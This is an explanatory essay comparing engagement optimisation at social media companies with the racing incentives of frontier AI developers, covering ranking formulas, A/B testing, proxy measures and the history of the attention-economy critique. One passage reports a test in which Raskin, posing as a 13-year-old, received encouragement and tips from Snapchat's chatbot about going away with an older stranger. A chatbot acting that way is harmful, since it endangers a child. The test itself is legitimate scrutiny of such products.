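# Engagement optimisation in technology companies and the incentives of AI developers: how far the comparison holds

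## Engagement, proxy measures and competition: the basic ideas

Engagement optimisation means choosing a product's design, and the order in which it displays content, according to how much they increase measured use, such as time spent, clicks, comments and return visits. Social media companies, most of which depend on advertising revenue, rely on it heavily. Since the early 2010s critics, some of them former employees of technology companies, have argued that the practice holds people's attention even where it leaves them worse off. Since 2023 some of the same critics have applied the argument to the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which in their view compete so hard to be first that none can be careful without falling behind. Both arguments rest on the claim that incentives from revenue and competition can lead a firm to results that few people inside it would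 have chosen. Judging whether the claim holds in both industries, and for the same reasons, requires a few ideas from product engineering and economics.

### Choosing a metric and testing against it

People in the industry use "engagement" to mean both a metric and an ideology. In *Against Engagement* (2024), the legal scholars Richards and Hartzog define the metric as covering time, attention and other interactions with a service, and the ideology as the belief that more of these is always better. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan defines the metric as any score that depends only on what the user does from moment to moment. A company may care about next year's revenue, or about whether its users are glad they joined, but these goals give little guidance on which post to show a particular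 person at a particular moment. Clicks are more useful for that decision, and the company can record them within seconds.

Suppose a team measures success by daily time in the app, and a designer proposes that the next video should start automatically. The team runs an A/B test, in which software randomly assigns users to two groups, gives autoplay to only one, and compares the average time each group spends in the app over the following week or two. Because the groups are random, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from autoplay. If time went up, the team keeps the change. A large firm may run thousands of these tests a year. A few hundred small changes chosen this way can make a product hard to stop using, even if nobody ever decides that it should be.

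The method is good at detecting quick effects on individuals but poor at detecting much else. Narayanan describes a user who enjoys an app for six months, then decides it has brought no lasting benefit and leaves. By then the company has made countless changes and cannot tell which of them drove the user away, because few tests run that long. In one long test, Facebook found that extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Even a very long test can miss harm to society at large. If a design damages public debate, it affects users in both groups, so comparing them may show no difference.

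### The ranking score

Most of the optimisation on a social media platform happens in its recommender, the software that picks what each user sees. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together the usual sequence from company posts, academic papers and leaked documents. Automated filters first remove forbidden material. A rough selection then cuts what may be millions of items to about 500 candidates, a ranking stage gives each candidate a score, and a last stage shuffles the list for variety. The score has much the same form on every major platform for which information is public:

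score = (w₁ × P₁) + (w₂ × P₂) + … + (wₙ × Pₙ)

Each P is the probability that the user will take a certain action, such as liking or commenting, if the post appears. A machine-learning model estimates it from past behaviour, and the estimate can be wrong. Each w is a weight that reflects the company's policy on how much to value that action. Actions that signal dislike can have negative weights. Engineers can set the weights by hand or let software search for those that most improve an overall measure such as retention, the share of users who come back.

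An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A user might see either a friend's holiday photograph or a stranger's provocative political post. The photograph is more likely to get a like, while the political post is more likely to get a comment. A like has a weight of 1 throughout.

| Post (all numbers invented) | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment weighs 2 | Score if a comment weighs 10 |
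|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Political provocation | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.65 |

With a comment weight of 2, the photograph ranks first. The provocation ranks first at any weight above 3, and by a wide margin at 10, although the posts, the user and the predictions are the same. Suppose that reporting a post to the moderators is then given a weight of −200, and that the chance of a report is 0.0001 for the photograph and 0.002 for the provocation. Even with a comment weight of 10, the photograph now scores 0.28 and the provocation 0.25, so the photograph ranks first again.

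Facebook's weights reached the public only through leaks, but X, formerly Twitter, has published its own. Narayanan, in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, called the 2023 release of its formula a first for a major platform, and in August 2026 the company published a much fuller version of the code. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report in Russian, listed the main weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for reporting it. The formula multiplies each weight by the probability of the action, not by a count, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, as some readers concluded. X's engineers added a note that a report is, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like. On those figures, the report term typically subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. The weights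 also change over time, and by December 2026 the weight for a like was 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who follows the code.

Thorburn and colleagues state that no real platform ranks its feed by engagement alone, since companies add terms that push down, for instance, low-quality news or pages that exist only to carry advertisements. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that on X, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score, and a post from an account the user does not follow loses a quarter. Still, these terms only adjust a sum of predicted actions, and that sum mostly determines the ranking.

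### What an hour of attention earns

Why would a company want the sum to be high? For a service that lives on advertising, the arithmetic is short:

revenue = users × hours per user × advertisements per hour × price per advertisement

In another invented example, a service has 100 million daily users. Each spends half an hour a day on it and sees 20 advertisements an hour, and the service earns one cent each time it shows an advertisement, or $10 million a day in total. Six more minutes per user would bring in another $2 million a day, if nothing else changed. Commercial television has worked on the same principle for decades, as Richards and Hartzog point out. Economists and others use the term "attention economy" for this trade, in which firms compete for people's limited attention, usually to sell it to advertisers.

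The equation is true by definition, so it is not evidence that any company maximises hours. A company could also raise revenue by showing more advertisements per hour, or by targeting them better and charging more for each. The four quantities affect one another. Too many advertisements drive people away, and extra minutes late at night may be worth less to advertisers than the first ten in the morning. Still, companies have a constant incentive to increase hours per user, because designers can change that number directly and measure it at once, and increasing it raises revenue if all else is equal.

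### When the measure and the goal come apart

Engagement is a proxy measure, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for something one cares about. Exam marks, for example, are a proxy for learning. A proxy may match its goal closely while nobody pays it much attention, then stop matching it once people pursue the proxy for its own sake, as when a school abandons other teaching to drill past papers.

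Kohavi and colleagues (2012) describe an experiment in which a bug in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, gave users very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people who do not find what they want search again, and advertisements look more useful next to bad results. Microsoft tracked Bing's progress by its share of searches and by revenue, so a team that kept every change that raised those two numbers would have kept the bug. *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter on A/B testing, describes the kind of remedy Bing adopted, which is to weigh revenue against signs of user satisfaction, such as the number of separate visits each user makes.

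Even a better proxy can fail to match what users value. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, when misleading thumbnails had become so common that it switched to expected viewing time, but viewers may not most value the videos they watch longest. People who make content also adapt to what a platform measures. X gives posts points for likely replies, so some users write posts designed to attract them. In the code that Mick examined, X had added labels for such posts. According to their description, the ranking ignores predicted replies to labelled posts, but Mick could not confirm that this step was switched on.

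None of this shows that engagement is a bad proxy for what users want. Defenders argue that people who spend hours on a service have revealed a preference for it. Critics such as Williams, a former Google employee, argue that nobody gets up in the morning hoping to spend as long as possible on social media (*Distraction by Design*, 2018). There is a fair amount of evidence on this question.

Some costs would remain even if the defenders were right about users. An externality is a cost that falls on people who are not party to a transaction, as when a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. Richards and Hartzog speak of external costs both to the people who use engagement-driven services and to society as a whole. In the economist's strict sense, only costs to outsiders count, and users are party to the deal, even if it is a poor one. The stricter usage is worth keeping because users'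 revealed preferences cannot settle whether other people have a complaint. Someone who enjoys false stories about an election may be getting exactly what they want from a feed, but their neighbours have to live with the election result and had no part in that choice.

### Two firms that would both rather hold back

The discussion so far has involved a single company. Competition adds a different problem, which economists usually present as a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by not holding back, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both held back than if neither did. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number is better for the firm concerned.

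| | Firm B holds back | Firm B pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A pushes ahead** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If firm B holds back, firm A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by pushing ahead. If B pushes ahead, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by pushing ahead. A therefore does better by pushing ahead whatever B does. The same is true for B, so they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3. Good intentions do not help much, because a firm that holds back alone gets the worst result in the table. A rule that binds both firms is more effective. For example, a penalty of 1.5 for pushing ahead reduces the 4 to 2.5 and the 2 to 0.5, which makes holding back the better choice whatever the other firm does.

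A small change in the numbers can remove the dilemma. Suppose that a firm that pushes ahead while its rival holds back gets 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because customers distrust a rushed product. Each firm now prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do so. Both may still push ahead out of mutual suspicion, but credible reassurance would be enough to stop them, without any penalty. The two situations can look the same from outside. To tell them apart, one has to know what a firm would do if it were sure that its rival would hold back, and firms are not often able to show this.

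A prisoner's dilemma between firms is not always bad for everyone else. Two petrol stations on the same road would both earn more if neither cut its prices, but neither can trust the other to hold back, so drivers pay less. Ordinary competition works this way. The public has a grievance only if the competition also harms people outside the firms, whether customers who cannot judge what they are buying or third parties who bear an externality.

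### The comparison with AI developers

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, each of which can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts. Such a company could hold back by testing a model for another three months before release, or by building its successor more slowly. If a model helps criminals break into a hospital's computers, patients who never used the model suffer much of the harm.

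Critics argue that frontier AI developers are following the same pattern as social media companies, with higher stakes. On their account, social media companies competed for attention, judged their products by engagement, and kept designs that hurt people because dropping them would have lost the companies money and users. Frontier AI developers compete to have the best model, and they release models sooner or with less care than they would in a less competitive market because a rival would otherwise get there first.

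That account combines two complaints. The first is that a firm pursues a measure that has diverged from what matters. The second is that several firms are in a race that none can stop running because the others will not. Either problem can occur without the other. A social network that lived on advertising would have a reason to rank by engagement even if it had no competitors, because it would still gain from every extra hour people spent on it. An AI developer whose managers measured the risks of a new model perfectly, and cared about them a great deal, might still release it early if they were convinced that a competitor was about to release something equally dangerous and that waiting would achieve nothing. A better metric, or a source of income other than advertising, might solve the social network's problem, but neither would help the AI developer, which needs some assurance that its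 competitors will wait as well.

Social media companies plausibly both optimise for a poor target and race against each other. Narayanan gives evidence of a race when he argues that a mainstream platform under competitive pressure cannot realistically offer only a chronological feed, and that TikTok's success has pushed Instagram and Facebook towards feeds that depend more on the algorithm and less on the user's own contacts. The Bing experiment is evidence of a poor target, and would be just as good evidence if Google did not exist. Critics who reason from social media to AI tend to draw on both kinds of example, but a case like Bing's gives no reason to expect AI developers to race. The relevant evidence for a race is what companies did, or declined to do, because of what they expected a competitor to do next.

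## How the critique arose and how it was carried over to AI

The complaint that firms chase a bad measure and the complaint that no firm can leave a race have separate histories. The idea they share, that attention is scarce, began as an observation about office paperwork. In 1969 the American economist Herbert Simon gave a lecture, published in 1971, on how organisations should use computers. People already worried about information overload, or having too much to read. Hapgood's blog post *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (2018) credits Simon with turning the discussion from the supply of information to the attention that information uses up.

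Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints Simon's illustration, a pair of rabbits that his neighbours had bought for their daughter. Simon observed that lettuce becomes scarce as rabbits multiply, and that attention becomes scarce in the same way as information grows. The reader, not the publisher, therefore bears most of the cost of information. Simon told friends to work out what their newspaper cost them if they counted the hours they spent reading it. The answer alarmed them, but they kept their subscriptions.

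In his lecture, Simon was advising managers, and he did not describe anyone trying to capture attention. He wanted computers that took in more information than they put out. He also expected ordinary people to cope by using rules of thumb, such as his father's advice never to sign anything while the salesman is in the room.

Michael Goldhaber, a physicist who had turned to writing about technology, added a motive. Goldhaber (1997) argued in *The Attention Economy and the Net* that people put things online because they want attention in return. The internet already carried far more information than anyone could want, so demand for information could not explain its growth. Attention is scarce, he argued, because a person can attend fully to only about one other person at a time, while there is no limit to how much attention someone can enjoy receiving. The result is a society of stars and fans,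 in which most people give more attention than they get. In *The Attention Economy*, the version published in the journal First Monday, Goldhaber predicted that this economy would replace the one based on money. Rishab Ghosh defended ordinary economics in the next issue, in a reply called *Economics is dead. Long live economics!*. Ghosh has turned out to be closer to right, since attention did not replace money, because companies found that they could collect attention and sell it.

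### The designers' side

Neither Simon nor Goldhaber explained how a product might win attention. The people who worked that out considered it a useful skill. According to MIT Technology Review (2010), B. J. Fogg coined the word "captology", from "computers as persuasive technology", in 1993, when he was a graduate student in psychology at Stanford. In *Captology*, Fogg (1997) introduced the subject to researchers who study how people use computers.

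A year later Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, defined persuasion as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change what people do, feel or think about something. An attempt requires intent, so rain does not persuade people to buy umbrellas, even though it makes them do so. Computers have no intentions of their own, so on Fogg's account the intent must come from people. It may come from the maker, as when a company designs a video game to teach children healthy habits, from whoever provides the device, as when a mother gives her son an electronic organiser in the hope that he will become tidier, or from the user, as when someone buys a calorie counter in order to eat less. Fogg admitted that these categories overlap, but they help to clarify the later dispute. Critics of engagement object to products whose makers want something that the user, on reflection, does not, and so have no objection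 to the calorie counter.

Fogg's own examples were benign, such as a heart-rate monitor that sounds an alarm when the wearer eases off and a cartoon guide that praises children for eating vegetables. In 2010 he recommended pill bottles with glowing caps, whose reminders grew more insistent the longer a patient ignored them, and said they raised compliance from 50% to between 80% and 90%. His laboratory, the Stanford Persuasive Tech Lab, says it began teaching the ethics of persuasion soon after it opened in 1997.

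Nir Eyal, who had worked in video games and advertising, turned this kind of psychology into a step-by-step method in his book *Hooked* (2014). Mind Tools (2024) describes his cycle as loosely based on Fogg's model of behaviour. *The Hooked Model*, on Eyal's website Nir and Far, follows an imaginary user, Barbra, through the cycle's four phases. A relative's photograph in her Facebook feed catches her eye (the trigger). She clicks on it and lands on Pinterest, a site for collecting pictures (the action). There she finds a mixture of dull and delightful images and cannot tell which will come next (the variable reward). Forty-five minutes later she is saving pictures and following other users (the investment), which gives the site data to make her next visit more tempting. After enough rounds, boredom prompts her to return without a photograph. A company with users like Barbra can spend less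 on marketing, and Eyal held that a firm's value increasingly depends on the strength of the habits it creates.

Eyal warned in the same piece that habits could become "wasteful addictions" if companies used them to exploit people. In a note to a later edition of *Hooked* he praised the life-changing products that readers had built with his methods, and the book's case studies are a Bible app and a fitness app. These examples are a fair defence of the techniques, but they don't show which uses a company will favour when its income depends on how much time people spend on its product. The book, which critics have often treated as a confession, is better evidence of what designers were attempting than of how well the attempt worked, since its example of Barbra is invented.

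### From a slide deck to a movement

Tristan Harris learned persuasive design in Fogg's laboratory, where his project partner was Mike Krieger, later a founder of Instagram. In a Stanford talk, *Making Technology Less Manipulative*, Harris (2017) described trying to use persuasive design for good. His start-up, Apture, let readers of a news site highlight a phrase to learn more about it, and he had recruited a dozen people with the promise of helping the world learn. But publishers such as The Economist paid for the software because it kept readers on their pages longer, and in the end the business measured only that. The problem of the proxy measure had arisen without pressure from a rival.

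Google took on the team, and Harris went to work on its email service, Gmail. The designers there discussed whether messages should bounce or slide, he recalled, and never asked when email improves anybody's life. In February 2013 he wrote a set of slides called *A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention*. The psychologist Paul Marsden later published the text in *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing*. Harris listed five human weaknesses that products exploit:

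- People underestimate how long an interruption will last.
- Rewards that come unpredictably hold people as slot machines do.
- People keep checking because they are afraid of missing something important.
- They act on impulse when nothing slows them down.
- They decide badly under stress.

Most of this was advice to designers, but Harris also made a claim that mattered for the later argument: successful products compete by exploiting these weaknesses, so a company cannot stop without giving up some of its success. He called the result an arms race and a tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each of them gains by taking more. The two complaints now appeared together in one text.

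At this stage Harris thought that Google could solve the problem, because it set the rules for notifications on more than half of the world's mobile phones, while start-ups were too small to change anything. He also thought Google had "fortunate incentives", because it made money by answering people's searches and sending them on their way. This was true of its search engine but not of YouTube, which Google also owned. By 2017 Harris was naming YouTube among the services whose owners depend on holding people's attention.

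Harris sent the slides to about ten colleagues. By the next morning 150 people were reading them at once, and later that day 450 were. Google's chief executive, Larry Page, heard about them in three meetings. The company let Harris spend the next three years studying the ethics of design, but it took longer to make a visible change to its products. Marsden regards the screen-time dashboard in Google's 2018 phone software as the outcome of five years' reflection, but allows that a cynic could call it public relations.

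Harris left and campaigned under the name Time Well Spent. In January 2017 he described what he called "the race to the bottom of the brain stem" to PBS News Hour, an American television programme. He explained that people have a fixed number of hours, so companies competing for them must appeal to ever more basic impulses. He blamed the advertising business model, but one of his own examples points to a wider cause. The head of Netflix had recently named sleep as a competitor, and Netflix carried no advertisements at the time. A subscription service also has reason to want its customers to watch often, since people tend to cancel services they seldom use.

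In 2018 Harris, Aza Raskin (the designer who devised infinite scroll) and Randima Fernando founded the Center for Humane Technology to carry on the campaign. By then Mark Zuckerberg had adopted its slogan, promising that time on Facebook would be "time well spent". The journalists Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel saw his enthusiasm as a bad sign. In *Why Silicon Valley can't fix itself* (2018) they argued that "tech humanism", their name for the movement's outlook, asked for better design without challenging the companies' ownership and power. They thought Facebook could accept this because fewer minutes of more absorbed attention might earn it just as much.

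### Commerce, freedom and data

Three books published between 2016 and 2019 gave the critique most of its theory, though they differ on what is wrong. In *The Attention Merchants* (2016), the legal scholar Tim Wu traced the business of selling people's attention to the New York Sun, which Benjamin Day launched in 1833 at a penny a copy when other papers cost six cents. Day lost money on the paper and made it back by selling advertisers access to its readers. Competitors copied him, and the penny papers were soon competing for attention with lurid stories, at the expense of accuracy. In 1835 the Sun reported that astronomers had seen winged people on the Moon. Wu worried mainly about how much of life this business should be allowed to occupy, since radio, television and the telephone each brought advertising into places and times that had been free of it.

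James Williams, who had worked on advertising at Google before he studied philosophy at Oxford, was more concerned with freedom. In *Freedom of Attention*, part of his book *Stand Out of Our Light*, Williams (2018) compared the competition for attention to a denial-of-service attack, in which hackers send a computer so many requests that it can no longer communicate with anyone else. He argued that people who are constantly distracted cannot do what they have decided to do, and may eventually stop deciding much at all. He did not think anybody intended this, and wrote that no designer ever entered the profession to make people's lives worse.

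In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, objected to technology companies taking people's data. She argued that Google discovered in its early years that it was collecting more data from people's searches than it needed to improve the search engine. It used the excess, which she called behavioural surplus, to predict which advertisements people would click on, and advertisers paid for the predictions. In her view, companies that sell predictions also come to want control over behaviour, because steering behaviour is the surest way to predict it.

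A product can raise one of these complaints without raising the others. A game that charges a monthly fee, carries no advertising and does no tracking would give Zuboff little to object to, but it would trouble Williams if its players could not bring themselves to stop playing. A thermostat that reports when its owner is at home would trouble Zuboff, even though it takes up little of the owner's time. A screen that plays advertisements at a petrol pump is the sort of intrusion Wu had in mind, even if it collects no data and is not habit-forming.

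Some readers replied that the critique was familiar. The writer L. M. Sacasas, in the newsletter *The Convivial Society*, drew on histories by Yves Citton and Jonathan Crary to trace the worry to the nineteenth century, when factory owners needed workers to watch machines all day and manufacturers had a glut of goods to sell. The French sociologist Gabriel Tarde observed in 1902 that advertising works by interrupting attention, and he wished for a "fameometer" to measure celebrity. By 1910 psychologists had run hundreds of experiments on attention to advertisements.

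If every generation believes its attention is collapsing, there is reason for some scepticism about the latest alarm. Sacasas drew a different lesson from the history. In his view, the same interests build distracting environments, treat the resulting inattention as a defect in the person, and then offer a remedy. His recent example is schooling during the pandemic, when children had to sit at a computer for hours and companies marketed software to check that they were paying attention.

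Williams accepted that today's persuasion has precedents, such as "claptrap", an eighteenth-century counterpart of clickbait. But he argued that it is more powerful than earlier forms, changes faster, and is controlled by fewer people. The last claim is easy to confirm, but the first is disputed, and the newness of the technology does not settle it.

Sacasas and Citton also object to treating attention as a problem each person has alone. Some of the movement's advice is open to this objection. Harris told PBS that he kept only tools such as maps on his phone's home screen and hid everything else in folders. When his phone buzzed during the interview, he looked at it and offered this as proof that knowing the tricks is no protection. The objection is weaker against the movement's theory. Williams argued that the competition for attention both frustrates individuals and hides the common interests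 of families and countries, and he wanted the public to treat the design of technology as a political matter.

Williams's answer to people who asked for proof is less satisfactory. He held that technology changes too fast and users differ too much for science ever to establish exactly which designs do which harm, and that waiting for it to do so would be like asking to check that an advancing army has bullets in its guns. But here he assumes that the technology is a threat, and the doubters want to know whether it is. And if no study could count against the thesis, its supporters cannot fairly cite studies in its favour.

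### *The Social Dilemma* and the charge of "criti-hype"

The critique reached a mass audience in 2020 with the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*, which more than 100 million people have seen, according to the podcast *The Great Simplification*. Harris, Raskin and Zuboff appear in it, along with several former employees of the large platforms. Between the interviews, actors play a teenager and the three men who run his feed from a control desk and tempt him back whenever he puts down his phone. Facebook called the film sensational and replied that a 2018 change to its ranking had cut the time people spent on its service by 50 million hours a day.

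In April 2021 Harris testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside executives from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. He told the senators that asking such companies to repair public debate was like asking the heads of oil companies to stop climate change. On this view, better moderation could not help much because the harm came from the business itself. Frances Haugen did not leak Facebook's internal documents until a few months later, so Harris was still arguing mostly from incentives and what designers had told him.

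In a February 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel criticised what he called "criti-hype", criticism that accepts an industry's boasts about its own power but presents them as threats instead of promises. He gave *The Social Dilemma* and Zuboff's book as examples. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow had made a related case in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), where he argued that claims of near-total influence over users come from the sales material that technology companies show to advertisers. He thought monopoly explained the companies' power better than mind control did.

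In his 2017 talk Harris cited Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had promised to sway voters with psychological profiles. Britain's data protection regulator investigated the company and reported in 2020 that its methods were mostly well known and widely available, and that some of the company's staff had doubted the advertised results. Harris also told PBS that Twitter delayed the count of new notifications by two or three seconds so that checking it would feel like playing a slot machine. He offered no evidence that this was the purpose, and a page that was slow to load would produce the same delay.

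Vinsel's objection is stronger against the argument about persuasion than against the argument about attention. A company can keep people scrolling for another ten minutes without being able to change anyone's vote, and its A/B tests measure those minutes directly. No comparable test supports public claims that technology can reprogram a population.

### *The AI Dilemma*

Williams suggested in 2018 that persuasion might turn out to be AI's most successful application. He wrote that training software to advertise is much like training it to play chess, since both involve optimising a single number. He still saw AI as a tool of the attention economy. The claim that AI developers themselves repeat the pattern of social media came five years later.

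Harris told The Great Simplification that people inside AI companies telephoned him and Raskin in January 2023 to say that a large advance, OpenAI's GPT-4, was coming and that the race between developers was out of control. He said he had not been following AI and asked why the many people working on AI safety were not handling the problem. He and Raskin then interviewed about a hundred people and put together a talk, *The AI Dilemma*, which the Center for Humane Technology says was recorded on 9 March 2023 and has had 3.6 million views.

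Harris and Raskin opened with three rules about new technology:

1. Whoever invents a new technology uncovers a new class of responsibilities.
2. If the technology confers power, it starts a race.
3. If nobody coordinates the race, it ends in tragedy.

They illustrated the first rule with privacy, saying that nobody needed a legal right to it until cheap cameras came on the market, or a right to be forgotten until computers could store everything. The other two rules restate the arms race described in the 2013 slides as a general law, and the talk's main evidence for it was the history of social media.

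Harris and Raskin called that history humanity's "first contact" with AI. In their view, the recommender behind a feed was already a simple kind of AI, and even that was enough to cause addiction, polarisation and false news, though its makers had meant only to maximise engagement. "Second contact" was with generative AI, which produces text, images and voices instead of selecting them. They thought society had lost in the first contact because people looked at the benefits, which were real, and then at each harm separately, and so missed the competition behind all the harms. By the time anyone understood it, newspapers, election campaigns and teenagers' friendships depended on the platforms, which made them very hard to regulate. Harris and Raskin therefore wanted action on generative AI before society came to depend on it in the same way.

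Harris and Raskin cited the speed of ChatGPT's growth as evidence of a new race. It reached 100 million users in two months, whereas Instagram took two and a half years and Facebook four and a half. Microsoft was building a chatbot into the Windows taskbar. Snapchat, which had many teenage users, had already added one because, according to Harris, it could not risk being the company that did not. Raskin tested Snapchat's chatbot by posing as a 13-year-old who was about to go away with a much older stranger, and it responded with encouragement and tips. The episode partly illustrates both complaints, since the company hurried because others were hurrying, and its product pleased the user when it should have warned of the danger. Harris and Raskin expected more of this in what they called a "race to intimacy", in which companies compete to supply the chatbot that a person confides in most.

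They asked developers to slow the public release of models and said explicitly that research could continue. They wanted developers to show that a model was safe, as makers of aircraft and medicines must, and they pointed to the treaties that ended most above-ground nuclear testing. They answered the worry that China would pull ahead by saying that Chinese developers were following American ones and learning from the models that American companies released. A television interviewer asked Harris that spring whether any chief executive could really pause. He agreed that it was unrealistic to ask one company to do so. He said the race to deploy had become a "race to recklessness" because companies could not move that fast and also get it right. That month he also signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the training of models stronger than GPT-4, which was more than he had asked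 for in his own talk.

Parts of the talk are open to Vinsel's complaint. Harris and Raskin said that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from uncontrolled AI at 10% or more. The figure came from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. About one in six of the invited researchers replied, and only some of those were asked about losing control. Harris and Raskin also predicted that 2024 would bring "the last human election", after which whoever had more computing power would win. There is little sign that computing power has decided any election since. Their forecasts of technical progress have held up much better. They said that even specialists kept underestimating the next year's models, and that has remained true.

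### A race without its economics

The sociologist Mark Carrigan made a different objection in an April 2023 blog post, *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma*. He found it "rather impressive" that the speakers could discuss a race dynamic without discussing the political economy of the technology sector, by which he meant, roughly, who owns the companies, who finances them and what their backers expect in return. He placed the talk in the tradition of tech humanism that Tarnoff and Weigel had criticised, though he valued its discussion of intimacy.

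The charge is slightly too strong. Harris and Raskin did say that the race was for profit, and that AI research had moved from universities into a few companies because only they could afford billion-dollar computing clusters. But under their second rule, powerful technology starts a race whatever the economic system, and the solution they looked for was an agreement among the companies already in the race. If they are right about the cause, little except such an agreement will stop it. If the race is fast because of how investors finance AI, a government might slow it by changing what is profitable, without any developer having to trust another.

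In *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media*, an article for The Economist, Harris (2024) argued that anyone who examines the incentives behind AI can predict its effects, as a few people had done with social media. He named engagement as the incentive behind social media, and the pressure to be first to market as the incentive behind AI. Although these incentives differ, he reasoned about both industries in the same way, predicting what a company will do from what it gains. He also called for a liability law that would make companies pay substantial sums when their products do harm. Such a law works like the penalty in a prisoner's dilemma.

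The list of dangers also grew. In 2023 Harris and Raskin treated AI escaping human control as a real concern but not their subject. In a 2025 TED talk Harris described a narrow path between chaos, if everyone has powerful AI, and tyranny, if only a few do. By March 2026, when *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which he appears, opened in cinemas, he was listing loss of control alongside unemployment, surveillance and the concentration of wealth. In an interview on The Great Simplification he said that social media had been a "baby AI" that only chose the order of posts, and that even this had damaged democracies and produced an anxious generation. Researchers still dispute how much of either social media caused. Harris also argued in the interview that the benefits of AI do not offset its dangers, because an AI that cures cancer does not stop another from escaping control, while loss of control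 could wipe out the benefit of the cure.

Justin Rosenstein, who helped to create Facebook's Like button and appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, has given the fullest answer to Carrigan from inside the movement. In *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People*, Rosenstein (2026) recalled that he had hoped the button would connect friends, but wrote that it became a device for holding attention because addiction pays better than connection. AI researchers usually worry about whether a system will do what people ask of it. Rosenstein is concerned with what people will ask for, which he thinks will be whatever the economy rewards. His examples go well beyond technology, to food companies that profit from sugar and an American health system that spends thirty times as much on managing disease as on keeping people well. He wants the public to decide more directly what the economy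 pays for, through local experiments such as budgets that residents vote on. This is political economy, but it is so general that it explains little about AI developers in particular, since the same incentives are supposed to account for candy bars and opioids.

Other writers have compared the two industries without relying on a race. *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, an essay on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog, starts with advertising and surveillance. Most people have learned to scroll past the advertisements in search results, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice will find it hard to tell whether it mentions a product because the product is good or because the manufacturer paid.

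Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, published on 30 November, develops the same worry with Zuboff's vocabulary. Luca Belli co-founded the team at Twitter that studied the ethics of its algorithms. He writes that social media companies had to guess what people wanted from what they clicked on, whereas people tell a chatbot directly, sometimes sharing secrets they have told nobody else. OpenAI already shows advertisements to some ChatGPT users. Belli also argues for outside audits, drawing on researchers' experience with social media. Platforms let researchers see their data in the late 2010s and later withdrew much of that access. Researchers could still learn something about a feed without the companies' help by recording what it showed on public profiles. Only the user and the company can see a conversation with a chatbot, so outside researchers have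 to ask users to donate their conversations.

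## Why platforms optimise for engagement

Platforms have withdrawn much of the data they once shared with researchers, but many of their internal documents are now public. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave American regulators and Congress a large collection of documents she had copied. In 2026 a trial in Los Angeles and a group of federal lawsuits in California brought out more, from Meta (Facebook's parent company), YouTube, TikTok and Snap. Employees wrote most of these documents for one another, which makes the documents better evidence of motive than press releases. However, Haugen and then lawyers suing the companies chose which ones to bring forward.

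### Revenue, targets and rivals

Facebook took in $86 billion in 2020, nearly all of it from advertisers paying for users' attention, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents. A company that earns its money this way cares about how much time people spend on its platform today and whether they will still use it in ten years. In a 2018 analysis, Facebook staff calculated that people who joined at 11 had almost four times the long-term retention of people who joined at 20. The chart appears in *Testimony of Rachel Lanier* (Lanier, 2026), a statement to a Senate subcommittee by one of the plaintiff's lawyers in the Los Angeles trial. Mark Zuckerberg told the jury that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Instagram's revenue. Both figures can be right, because teenagers may bring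 in much more revenue once they are adults.

Individual teams work towards more immediate targets. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube used its metrics to decide staff pay and to build its recommendation software. In a 2015 email, Zuckerberg set a goal of raising the time users spent by 12% the following year, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026).

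Targets like these suit A/B tests, which are best at measuring quick effects. When YouTube made autoplay the default in 2015, viewing time on desktop computers immediately rose by 8% and total viewing time by 4%. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), a study of court documents, reports that executives called it the most impactful launch in the company's history. An engineer can cite a number like that in a performance review. Finding out whether teenagers were sleeping less would have taken a separate, slower study, and a watch-time target gives nobody a reason to run one.

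Companies also want to win users' time from competitors. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that short videos had driven time on the app to record levels and that he aimed to get on track to pass TikTok. Duffy, Delouya and Miracle report in *Takeaways* that Zuckerberg told the jury Meta was trying to make its services more valuable and that time spent was a proxy for how it was doing against competitors. Even managers who doubt that more time means happier users may therefore want to know how much time people spend.

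### YouTube moves from views to hours

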